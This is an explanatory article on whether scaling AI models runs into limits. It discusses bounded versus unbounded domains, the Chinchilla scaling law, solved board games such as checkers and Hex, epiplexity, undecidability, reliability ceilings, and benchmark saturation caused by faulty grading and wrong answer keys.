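# Limits to AI capability gains from scaling: finite domain knowledge and varying task difficulty

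## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Scaling an artificial intelligence model means making it larger, training it with more computation or data, or using more computation each time it answers. Scaling has greatly improved language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. How long the gains can continue depends partly on the models and partly on how much there is to learn. A person who has played tic-tac-toe for an afternoon will not improve with another year of practice, because there is nothing left to learn. Most fields contain far more knowledge than tic-tac-toe, but perhaps still a finite amount. If so, scaling would exhaust them one after another. Tasks also vary widely in difficulty, so models might learn all there is to know in some fields almost at once and in others only after a very long time. A forecaster of AI progress has to work out how finite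 knowledge and varying difficulty combine.

The question took this form in May 2022, in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is often discussed. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) asked whether anyone could predict a model's score on a given task from how the score had risen with model size so far. Vance concluded from published results that nobody could, but other users disagreed. One commenter began with the tasks rather than the data. The commenter assumed that larger models will not keep improving at tic-tac-toe, because the game is finite and simple and a model soon plays it perfectly. Tic-tac-toe is therefore a bounded, easy task in a four-cell grid that classifies tasks as bounded or infinite, and as easy or hard.

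| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Tic-tac-toe | Chess |
| Infinite | Learning the names of newly founded companies | Mathematics |

The commenter placed only tic-tac-toe and mathematics; chess and company names could plausibly fill the other two cells. The rules of chess fix a best move in every position, but there are far too many positions to work through. A company's name takes a moment to learn, but new ones keep appearing. For mathematics, the commenter cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. A mathematician can add such a statement or its negation as a new axiom and repeat the process without end, though the commenter conceded that the results might eventually be of no use to anyone.

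On this view, most AI tests measure a collection of finite pieces of human skill with language. The commenter guessed that "domain knowledge will mostly always be BOUNDED", while difficulty would vary a lot from task to task. A domain here is a field of tasks that draw on a common body of knowledge, such as tax law or number theory. It is bounded if a finite amount of knowledge is enough for the best possible performance on every task in it. A bounded domain can still contain infinitely many tasks. For example, there are infinitely many sums, but one short procedure handles them all. The commenter offered the guess as an assumption, without evidence, and it could easily be wrong for some of the domains people care about most.

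### How a model learns, and how people measure it

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have more than a trillion parameters, and training means adjusting them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training sequence, which starts with random parameters and a very large body of text. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. Because nobody has to label the text, it can run to trillions of tokens.

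Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, but the model is not yet much use for any particular job, so developers adapt it in further stages called posttraining. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning therefore draws on the outcomes of the model's own attempts rather than on the human writing used in pretraining. This difference matters a lot to the question of whether models will run out of things to learn.

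The basic measure of pretraining is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gave the real next token a probability p, the penalty for that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and 0 when p is 1. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options among which the model is choosing. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to ten options.

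Most users care more about whether a model can pass an exam or fix a program than about its loss. Researchers compare models on such abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Loss and benchmark scores generally improve together, but they are different quantities, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion about the limits of scaling.

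### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts the loss or some other measure from the resources spent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed the form that has since become standard:

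L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to their training runs. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. These terms shrink as powers of N and D, so doubling N always multiplies A/N^a by 2^−a.

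E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. For example, no amount of training can make the next word certain after "her favourite colour is". An earlier formula, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, has no such term, so taken literally it lets the loss fall to zero rather than stop at E.

The table shows how loss approaches its floor in four models of increasing size. It uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, read off a published chart, because the 2022 constants did not match the data. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values made the mismatch worse. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Each model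 has 20 tokens of text per parameter, about the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so each row takes a hundred times as many as the one above it.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations (6ND) | Size term | Data term | Loss | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | |
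| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation removes about 56% of the remaining distance between the loss and E. The loss never reaches E, and each increase lowers it by less than the one before. The last increase takes ten thousand times as much computation as the first and lowers the loss by less than a fifth as much. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing among, falls from 12.6 to 6.5, and its floor is 6.2.

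The floor is uncertain, so this table can't reliably show where progress will end. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the floor, E, at 1.6934. With their constants, the trillion-parameter model in the bottom row would reach a loss of about 1.79, which is below the floor that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate. The two fits use largely the same experiments, but their floors differ by twice the remaining distance the table gives for the last model. The bottom two rows also lie well outside the range of the original runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (September 2026) still fits the same five constants, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts large runs poorly from small ones, and that the errors grow with the gap in computation.

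The formula also assumes a supply of new text. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on more tokens than their collection held. A token used twice in training counts twice in D, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may learn less from it the second time. The diminishing returns in the table therefore apply to a model that always has new text to train on, and they should set in sooner if that text runs out.

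The loss is also an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in ten thousand belongs to number theory, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1, an enormous gain in that subject. The average falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on a chart. A nearly flat loss curve is therefore compatible with large gains on particular tasks, and a forecaster needs an argument about tasks as well as about loss.

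### The argument in premises

The commenter's grid suggests such an argument. It has two premises:

1. Performance on each bounded task follows a logistic curve as models become more capable: it rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling.
2. The curves start to rise at different scales, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Performance on any one task therefore stops improving once models' ability far exceeds the task's difficulty, but total performance across all tasks can keep rising as long as some remain unsolved.

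The score on a task is c / (1 + e^(−k(x − d))), where x is the model's capability, c the ceiling, k the steepness of the curve and d the task's difficulty. With a ceiling of 1, the difficulty is the capability at which the model has an even chance of success. For example, five tasks might have difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with a ceiling of 1 and a steepness of 3. At capability 2, the score on the easiest task is 0.95, and another unit of capability adds less than 0.05 to it. The total across the five tasks still rises from 1.50 at capability 2 to 2.50 at capability 3, 3.50 at capability 4 and 4.45 at capability 5. Because there are no harder tasks left to improve on, the next unit adds only 0.50 and the one after it 0.05. A forecaster who had seen only the totals up to capability 4 would have seen a straight line and could not have predicted this slowdown from it.

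*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-shaped curves), which people use to argue against forecasts of rapid progress. Alexander grants that the slogan is technically true. It is also true of the five tasks, individually and combined, but it can't be used to predict whether the total bends at capability 5 or at capability 50, because that depends on how many hard tasks there are.

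Both premises are open to challenge. The logistic curve was only the commenter's default expectation for finite tasks, though others in the same thread shared it. It also assumes that a task has a ceiling. Some people deny this for richer skills, such as doing science, and for them the question of when such a skill will saturate is badly posed. The second premise, that tasks vary in difficulty, could also fail. If most tasks turned out to be about equally difficult, they would level off together and the total would stop growing too.

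Someone who accepts both premises can still expect scaling to stop producing gains soon, because the argument covers the gain from each unit of capability but not the computation needed to reach it. Each unit may take ten or a hundred times as much computation as the previous one, so many tasks could remain unsolved while the next one requires more computation than anyone can obtain. Gains will continue for a long time only if there are many unsolved tasks and enough computation to keep solving them.

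### Three things that people call a limit

People tend to say that AI has hit a limit when a performance curve flattens. They may mean any of three things, all of which chess can illustrate.

Performance may stop improving because the task allows no better result. If a program already plays a won endgame perfectly, a larger program can't improve on the win. The irreducible loss E is this kind of limit, but it applies only to predicting text, not to chess or medicine.

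Alternatively, the learner may have already learned everything in its material. For example, a chess program that studies only recorded human games can't improve by studying them further once it has learned everything in them, even though better chess is possible. It might still improve by playing against itself.

Or the test may no longer be able to show improvement. If a program already beats every opponent in a tournament, a stronger program will get the same perfect score, and the organisers will not see the difference until they invite stronger opponents. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another.

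On a chart the three look alike, although the first is permanent and the other two may not be. The commenter with the grid ran into this problem on a task they tentatively read as "auto debugging". Scores jumped between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 62 billion, then stalled far below 100%. The commenter mainly suspected that perhaps two thirds of the questions couldn't be answered by reasoning, but also wondered whether the training text had contained too little about the subject. One explanation puts the limit in the task and the other in the training text, and the scores alone don't show which is right.

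A forecaster therefore has to answer some questions before others, and the sections below follow that order. A flat score means little until the forecaster knows whether the domain is bounded and how high a score its tasks allow. The next questions are how fast a learner uses up the domain and how difficulty is spread within it, which determine when a flat stretch should appear. The forecaster needs all these answers before it is safe to interpret a flat benchmark, extend a curve beyond existing models, or combine separate domains into one forecast.

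## Deciding whether a domain's knowledge is bounded

A forecaster judging whether a domain is bounded has to choose whether to count the situations that can arise, the rules that govern them, the facts people have recorded, or the skills a perfect performer would need. These counts often lead to different conclusions, and only the count of skills shows whether the domain is bounded.

The knowledge needed to play Nim perfectly is bounded, even though the game has infinitely many positions. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The piles can be any size, but a rule that Bouton published in 1901 covers every position, so a player who knows it has nothing left to learn about the game. The player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player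 to move will lose to a perfect opponent. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even on each turn. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1. Taking two objects from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every count even.

Chess has short rules and finitely many positions. The knowledge needed to play it perfectly must be bounded, because a finite table of the best move for every position would be enough. But nobody has such a table or knows a rule that could replace it, like the one for perfect play in Nim.

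Counting recorded facts is the most misleading way to decide whether a domain's knowledge is bounded. People have written down finitely many facts about every subject, so every domain would qualify as bounded, including mathematics. The count measures how much a model could learn from existing text, which may be far less than there is to know.

### Missing knowledge and missing computation

What chess players lack is computation. In 1913 Zermelo proved that every finite two-player game without chance or hidden information has a fixed result under perfect play: a win for one particular side, or a draw. A procedure called backward induction finds out which. It starts with the final positions and gives each a value v for the player to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works back through earlier positions s with the formula

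v(s) = the largest value of −v(s′) over all legal moves,

where s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. When the procedure reaches the opening position, it has found perfect play, using no facts beyond the rules.

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, so any computer can solve it at once. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues took 18 years, including a long break, to solve it (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). They used backward induction to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, and compressed these results into a 237-gigabyte database. They then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play needed for the proof reached positions in the database. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, about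 one in five million of the total, and proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

Checkers has been weakly solved, meaning there is a known strategy that guarantees the best result from the start of the game. A strong solution would cover every legal position. The program behind the weak solution needed little knowledge of checkers beyond the rules. The team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the results for positions with up to eight pieces. In 2001 the same computation took a month because computers had become faster, not because anyone had learned more about checkers.

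Chess has far more positions than checkers. Tromp estimated the number in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* from a random sample of two million positions, each of which he and others checked for legality. A billion computers that each handled ten billion positions a second would need about 10^18 years to go through them all. Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 diagrams are possible if pawns never promote, but going through that many could still take the same computers more than a hundred billion years. A weak solution would need only some of the positions, but if it needed one in five million, as in checkers, that would still be about 10^38.

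A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and enthusiasts have completed tables for all endings with up to seven, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Tables for eight pieces are much larger. Those announced in Lichess' *Op1* cover only some of the eight-piece endings and take up 63 tebibytes. The largest single eight-piece ending has 87 trillion positions, according to a count by Kirill Kryukov that syzygy quotes in *Tablebase suggestion*. That is more than twice as many as the entire checkers database holds.

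A shortcut could make all these counts irrelevant, as it does in Nim. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play in chess on an n×n board grows exponentially with n. This rules out a fast method that works on every board size, but not a shortcut specific to the ordinary 8×8 board.

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, measured how far compact rules go in practice. A language model wrote the weights of small game-playing neural networks from each game's rules alone, without training. Where the hand-written rules chose a wrong move, a table of exceptions corrected it. Nim needed no exceptions and tic-tac-toe about 18 per thousand positions. Two simple chess endings needed the full thousand, so the only exact network was the one that stored every position separately. But these numbers measure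 only how well one construction did. Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, needed 890 exceptions per thousand, although mathematicians have known a short formula for it for more than a century.

The same experiment suggests that holding either knowledge or computation fixed while adding the other can show which one a system lacks. Without the table of exceptions, the two chess networks succeeded in 84.9% and 100% of cases when the task was an immediate checkmate, but in only 0.57% and 9.13% when they had to play out the whole ending. An opponent with the same hand-written evaluation that also searched two moves ahead, one by each side, beat the constructed network every time, although the extra search added no facts. A forecaster can run this test on a language model by giving it a reference book in one trial and more time to reason in another. If the book helps and the extra time does not,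 the model lacked knowledge.

### Exams, law and the rest of the grid

Outside games, situations are hard to count, but a forecaster can often estimate how much a perfect performer would have to know. Suppose a licensing exam draws on 20,000 facts and rules of about 20 words each. The syllabus is then 400,000 words, or a few long books. The exam is bounded because every new question must still come from that syllabus. It's also easy as the grid defines it, at least for a model that trains on trillions of words and can apply what it has read.

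Legal knowledge is bounded only if the date is fixed. On any given day a country has a finite number of statutes and rulings, but legislators and judges keep adding to them. If 5% of the rules change each year, a model that learned all of them three years ago and can't look anything up would be correct on about 86% (0.95^3) of today's rules. A larger model trained on the same text would do no better on the changed rules, while a small one with access to the current statutes might do very well. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the domain is the law of a particular year or the law as it develops, and whether the model may look things up.

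| Domain | Situations | What would be enough for best performance | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 positions | A short table | Bounded, easy |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 positions | From the opening, a search program with a database of 39 trillion positions | Bounded, hard |
| Chess | About 4.8 × 10^44 positions | The rules and an impossible amount of computation, or an unknown shortcut | Bounded, hard |
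| Go | About 10^170 positions | As for chess | Bounded, hard |
| Licensing exam | Endless questions on a fixed syllabus | The syllabus and the skill to apply it | Bounded, fairly easy |
| Law that changes yearly | Endless over time | The current text and legal skill | Bounded on any one date, infinite over time |
| Mathematics | Infinite | No finite set of axioms | Infinite, hard |

### The Hex experiment

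To study how a learner approaches the limit of a bounded domain, researchers need a domain with a known limit and an adjustable size. The board game Hex has both. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained neural networks on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9. He stopped at 9×9 because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly up to that size and could serve as a benchmark for perfect play.

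The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method that uses no human games. A network proposes moves, a search looks ahead from them and finds better ones, and the network then trains on games that this stronger combination plays against itself. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Snapshots played one another 1,024 times per pair, for about 700 million matches in total. He used the results to rate the snapshots on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. He set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

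Each training run followed a rough S-curve, starting at random play, climbing and then levelling off. Many runs levelled off below perfect play because their networks were too small. Jones therefore took the best rating that any network reached with each amount of computation. These best ratings also rose and then levelled off, but at zero, the rating of perfect play. The best networks played about evenly with MoHex over 128 games on each board, which is strong evidence of perfect play, though not proof that they would find the best move in every position.

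Between random and perfect play, the frontier was close to a straight line:

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the width of the board. A tenfold increase in computation adds about 500 Elo points, and a player trained with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games. Perfect play corresponds to an Elo of zero, which requires about 1.4 × 10^11 operations on the 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 on the 9×9 board. Adding one row and one column multiplies the required computation by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

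The range of computation over which play improves also widens on larger boards. Jones reports that the computation needed for any improvement over random play grows fourfold with each step in board size, although his printed constants imply only about twofold. Both figures are well below the sevenfold growth in the computation needed for perfect play. The pattern was regular enough that curves fitted to small boards predicted those for larger ones, and the prediction error fell exponentially as he added boards to the fit.

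Jones's Hex results are nearly ideal evidence for the argument about finite domains. The curves have the predicted S-shape and level off when there is nothing left to learn, and they level off later for harder versions of the task. The main reservation is that Hex has unusually simple rules and an exact measure of success. Jones suggested that the smoothness of the curves might be peculiar to Hex.

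The networks could also be surprisingly small. About 500,000 parameters were enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, whose 81 cells allow up to 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, arrangements of pieces. A network of that size can't store a table of positions, so it must have learned far shorter rules, which it combined with a search of only 64 positions per move. Estimating the necessary knowledge by counting positions would have given a figure more than thirty orders of magnitude too high.

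In Hex, learned knowledge and computation during play could also substitute for each other. For every tenfold increase in training, a player could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search at each move, until there was no search left to remove. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly on a board of any size by searching every line to the end, so the knowledge Hex requires is bounded in the strict sense, even across all board sizes. A player with limited time has to learn patterns instead, and larger boards have more patterns to learn.

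### Other board games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. The ratings of 1,326 Connect Four and 714 Pentago AI players rose linearly with the logarithm of network size, then leveled off near perfect play. A program that solves Connect Four exactly confirmed the ceiling in that game. The Pentago ceiling is less certain because the benchmark player was perfect only in the early part of the game.

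Extra training computation improved play less in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. If one player has r times as much training computation as the other, its expected score is 1 / (1 + r^(−α)). The exponent α was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, while Neumann and Gros calculate about 1.3 from the Hex data. Doubling one player's computation therefore gives it an expected score of about 59% in their games and 71% in Hex. They do not know why the exponents differ. The cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones varied the number of layers and they did not. For another bounded game, a forecaster can assume the same S-shape more safely than the same slope.

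Performance can peak as models grow because of a problem in training, even when there is more to learn in the domain. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained players for checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware players had not reached the highest possible level, because others trained with different settings earned higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in training. The larger networks became better at these positions and worse at the early ones, where games are more often decided.

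### How much a limited learner can find in simple rules

AlphaZero shows why it is hard to measure how much there is to know in a game. The game's rules and AlphaZero's training method fit in a short program, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Standard information theory doesn't count this information as new. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a program on existing data can't raise this complexity by more than roughly the length of that program, so by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

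Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption that the learner has unlimited computation. Someone with unlimited computation would need only the rules of chess. Everyone else needs chess knowledge. They therefore define a measure for learners with a limit T on running time. Among all programs P that run within T and assign probabilities to the data X, they choose the one that minimizes

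|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))].

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The remaining term measures what still looks random to it. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a trivial one. A million alternating zeros and ones also have almost none, because a trivial program predicts them perfectly.

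Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight combinations are possible, so eight bits specify a complete rule. Language models were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could find no pattern in the result. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they used more computation, and they learned much more structure. All three rules are eight bits long, so the length of a domain's rules is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can learn from it.

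In another experiment with rule 54, extra computation made knowledge unnecessary. Models that predicted the final row directly seem to have learned a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably because they could just apply the rule 48 times. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual and expect that, with natural data and realistic budgets, more computation will reveal more structure. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, similarly points out that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

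Finzi and colleagues derive from the standard scaling law that the amount of such structure extractable from a fixed set of data approaches a limit as computation grows. This limit is proportional to D^(1−b), where D is the number of tokens and b is the exponent of the law's data term. If b is 0.37, about the value in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, ten times as much text contains roughly 4.3 times as much structure. Finzi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some families of data grows without limit as the data get longer. But the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, which is extremely slow, and epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not it is useful.

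### Whether mathematics can run out

The strongest candidates for unbounded domains are in mathematics. The commenter in the 2022 exchange argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and gave Euclid's geometry as an example. Euclid's first four postulates don't determine how many parallels to a line pass through a given point, and different answers lead to different geometries.

Undecidable problems make the case more precise, because each question has a definite answer. Turing's halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose some program H always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H exists. Adding a finite list of corrections to H can't fix this, because the result would be a program that always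 answers correctly, which is impossible. Every method therefore fails on infinitely many cases, and the domain is unbounded in the strict sense. Chess is bounded in this sense, because a short program could play it perfectly given enough time.

Yet the knowledge needed to solve the halting problem is bounded once program size is limited. Let k be the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that eventually stop. Writing k down takes at most 1,001 bits, about as much as a short text message. Anyone who knew k could run all these programs side by side until k of them had stopped, and would then know that the rest never will. At any given size limit, computation is much scarcer than facts, because the waiting time grows with the limit faster than any function a computer can calculate.

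A domain can have infinitely many true statements without having endless useful knowledge. For example, one method of addition covers infinitely many sums. At the other extreme, no common method covers all the statements. Chaitin proved that every formal system has some length L for which it cannot prove, for any specific string of digits, that the shortest program producing that string is longer than L. Almost all long strings do require programs longer than L, so the system cannot prove infinitely many truths of this kind. But learning one of them would hardly help with anything else. Useful knowledge lies somewhere between these extremes, and incompleteness results like Chaitin's do not show that it is endless.

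People are poor judges of what knowledge will be useful. One commenter gave hyperbolic geometry, an alternative to Euclid's, as an example of something most people probably consider useless. Mathematicians of the early nineteenth century had no practical use for curved geometries, but Einstein later needed them for his theory of gravity.

A less formal argument from the natural sciences is that each answer raises new questions. The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 suggested how cells copy their genes and led biologists to ask how genes encode proteins, then how cells switch genes on and off. Biology is therefore unlikely to run out of questions soon. But the pattern doesn't apply equally to every part of a science. Textbook descriptions of anatomy visible to the naked eye change little between editions, and measuring a drug's half-life to six decimal places would not change how doctors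 prescribe it.

Forecasters should ask whether a domain's users would notice further improvement. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), chess programs may be able to keep improving as computation grows by many orders of magnitude, but they have long been good enough to beat any human. Further improvement therefore makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still matters to someone who wants to beat the best existing program. That second person can treat chess as unbounded, because nobody will reach perfect play within the period of any realistic forecast. A ten-year forecast can therefore treat chess and mathematics the same way, even though only chess is bounded.

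## Estimating the highest score a task allows

Even someone who knows everything there is to know about a subject can get questions about it wrong. For example, no one can call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly on average, because nothing known before the toss determines how the coin will land. The ceiling c in the logistic formula can therefore be well below 1 for every model, however large. A forecaster will expect impossible gains if they set c too high, or mistake a pause for the end of progress if they set it too low.

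### The reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures how far the input of a task determines its output. The reliability ceiling of a task is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

X is the input, such as an exam question, and Y is the target output, such as the right answer. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is to someone who hasn't seen the input. With eight equally likely outputs, H(Y) is log2(8) = 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits the input provides about the output. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the input.

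Suppose a model has to predict which of eight equally popular dishes a restaurant guest will order. The uncertainty is 3 bits. The model learns from the prompt that the guest is vegetarian, which leaves four dishes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The prompt has removed 1 of the 3 bits, so R* is one third.

No model can do better than R*, because processing information can't add to it. A model turns the input X into an internal representation T, and T into an answer. Since T comes from X alone, it holds nothing about Y that X doesn't. The information that X and T together give about Y can be split up in two ways:

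I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

I(T;Y|X), the information T adds about Y once X is known, is zero, and I(X;Y|T) can't be negative. Therefore I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y). The same reasoning applies to the step from T to the answer. This is the data processing inequality. Even a model a thousand times larger, reasoning for any length of time, can't determine from the word "vegetarian" that this guest is allergic to nuts.

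Someone could tell it, though. Majumdar splits the gap below a perfect score into two parts:

1 − R* = δr + δu

More context can close the resolvable gap δr, but nothing can close the subjective gap δu. If the restaurant's booking record lists the nut allergy, which rules out two of the four vegetarian dishes, the record supplies another bit and raises the ceiling to two thirds. The guest will choose between the last two dishes on a whim, so δr and δu are one third each. Majumdar proves that reference documents, worked examples and tools can raise the ceiling by at most δr. Tasks fall into three types, depending on which gaps they have.

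| Type of task | Gap | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | Formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | δr only | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | δu, with or without δr | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

For a test that counts right answers, the ceiling is the probability of the most likely answer to each question, averaged over all the questions. R* is not a test score, so a forecaster can't use it directly as c. In the restaurant example, the best possible guess is right 25% of the time without the booking record and 50% of the time with it, while R* is 33% and 67%. The gap can be much larger. If 90% of the answers on a test are "no" and the questions contain no hint of which ones, R* is zero, but a model that always answers "no" scores 90%.

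R* also ignores how much computation a task requires. A chess position determines the result under perfect play, so R* is 1 even though nobody can work the result out. Errors that build up over a long answer can push real scores further below R*. R* also depends on which outputs count as the same. Thousands of programs can meet one specification, so a model has little chance of reproducing the exact program a particular programmer wrote, but it can reach 100% if any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

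### Low scores on writing tests

To see whether real benchmarks level off where the theory predicts, Majumdar compared the best scores on tests of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The first three groups came from an existing collection, and Majumdar added seven writing benchmarks. Majumdar used a saturation index to check whether the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. The saturated mathematics tests all had top scores near 100%. Most of the writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. Results for question answering were mixed. Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are often ambiguous, had levelled off far below full marks, while some tests of simpler facts had high scores and still distinguished between the top models.

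Differing ceilings would produce this pattern, but so would weak graders. A judge who never gives a story more than 8 out of 10 caps scores at 80%, and a judge who can't tell a good story from a very good one makes the best models look equal. A low R* for creative writing also doesn't by itself imply a low top score, because R* concerns a model's ability to recover one particular target output. A writing test usually has no such target, and many different stories could deserve full marks.

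One way to check whether models have reached the highest score a story-writing test allows is to include prize-winning human stories among their entries. If graders score the human stories clearly higher, the models stalled below the test's limit for some other reason. If the scores are the same, the limit probably lies in the grading.

Faulty grading can create a false ceiling in a subject where the true ceiling is high. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of physics benchmarks, whose problems mostly have definite answers. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. When two rival models score so similarly, the result looks like a ceiling. After the auditors removed flawed questions and repaired the grading, the scores rose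 to 78.7% and 75.7%.

The auditors also checked 152 cases from three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. Rule-based graders caused most of the faults in two of these benchmarks. Correcting the scores raised them by an average of 46 percentage points across the three. Majumdar's writing results therefore can't establish a ceiling until someone audits the graders the same way.

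### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader marks a right answer wrong if the official answer is mistaken. The technical report for an Arabic language model, *Jais 3* (2026), collects estimates of how often this happens. A 2021 analysis estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. *ArabicMMLU* puts the highest practical score on its own test at about 96%. Errors also occur outside older multiple-choice exams. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

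When a few per cent of a benchmark's questions are faulty, they barely matter for weak models but matter a great deal for models near the top score, because a better model makes fewer mistakes of its own while the faulty questions remain. The table uses MMLU's error rate and assumes, for simplicity, that a model never gets credit on a faulty question.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Reported score | Share of apparent mistakes due to faulty questions |
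|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.1% | 15% |
| 90% | 84.2% | 41% |
| 98% | 91.6% | 78% |
| 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

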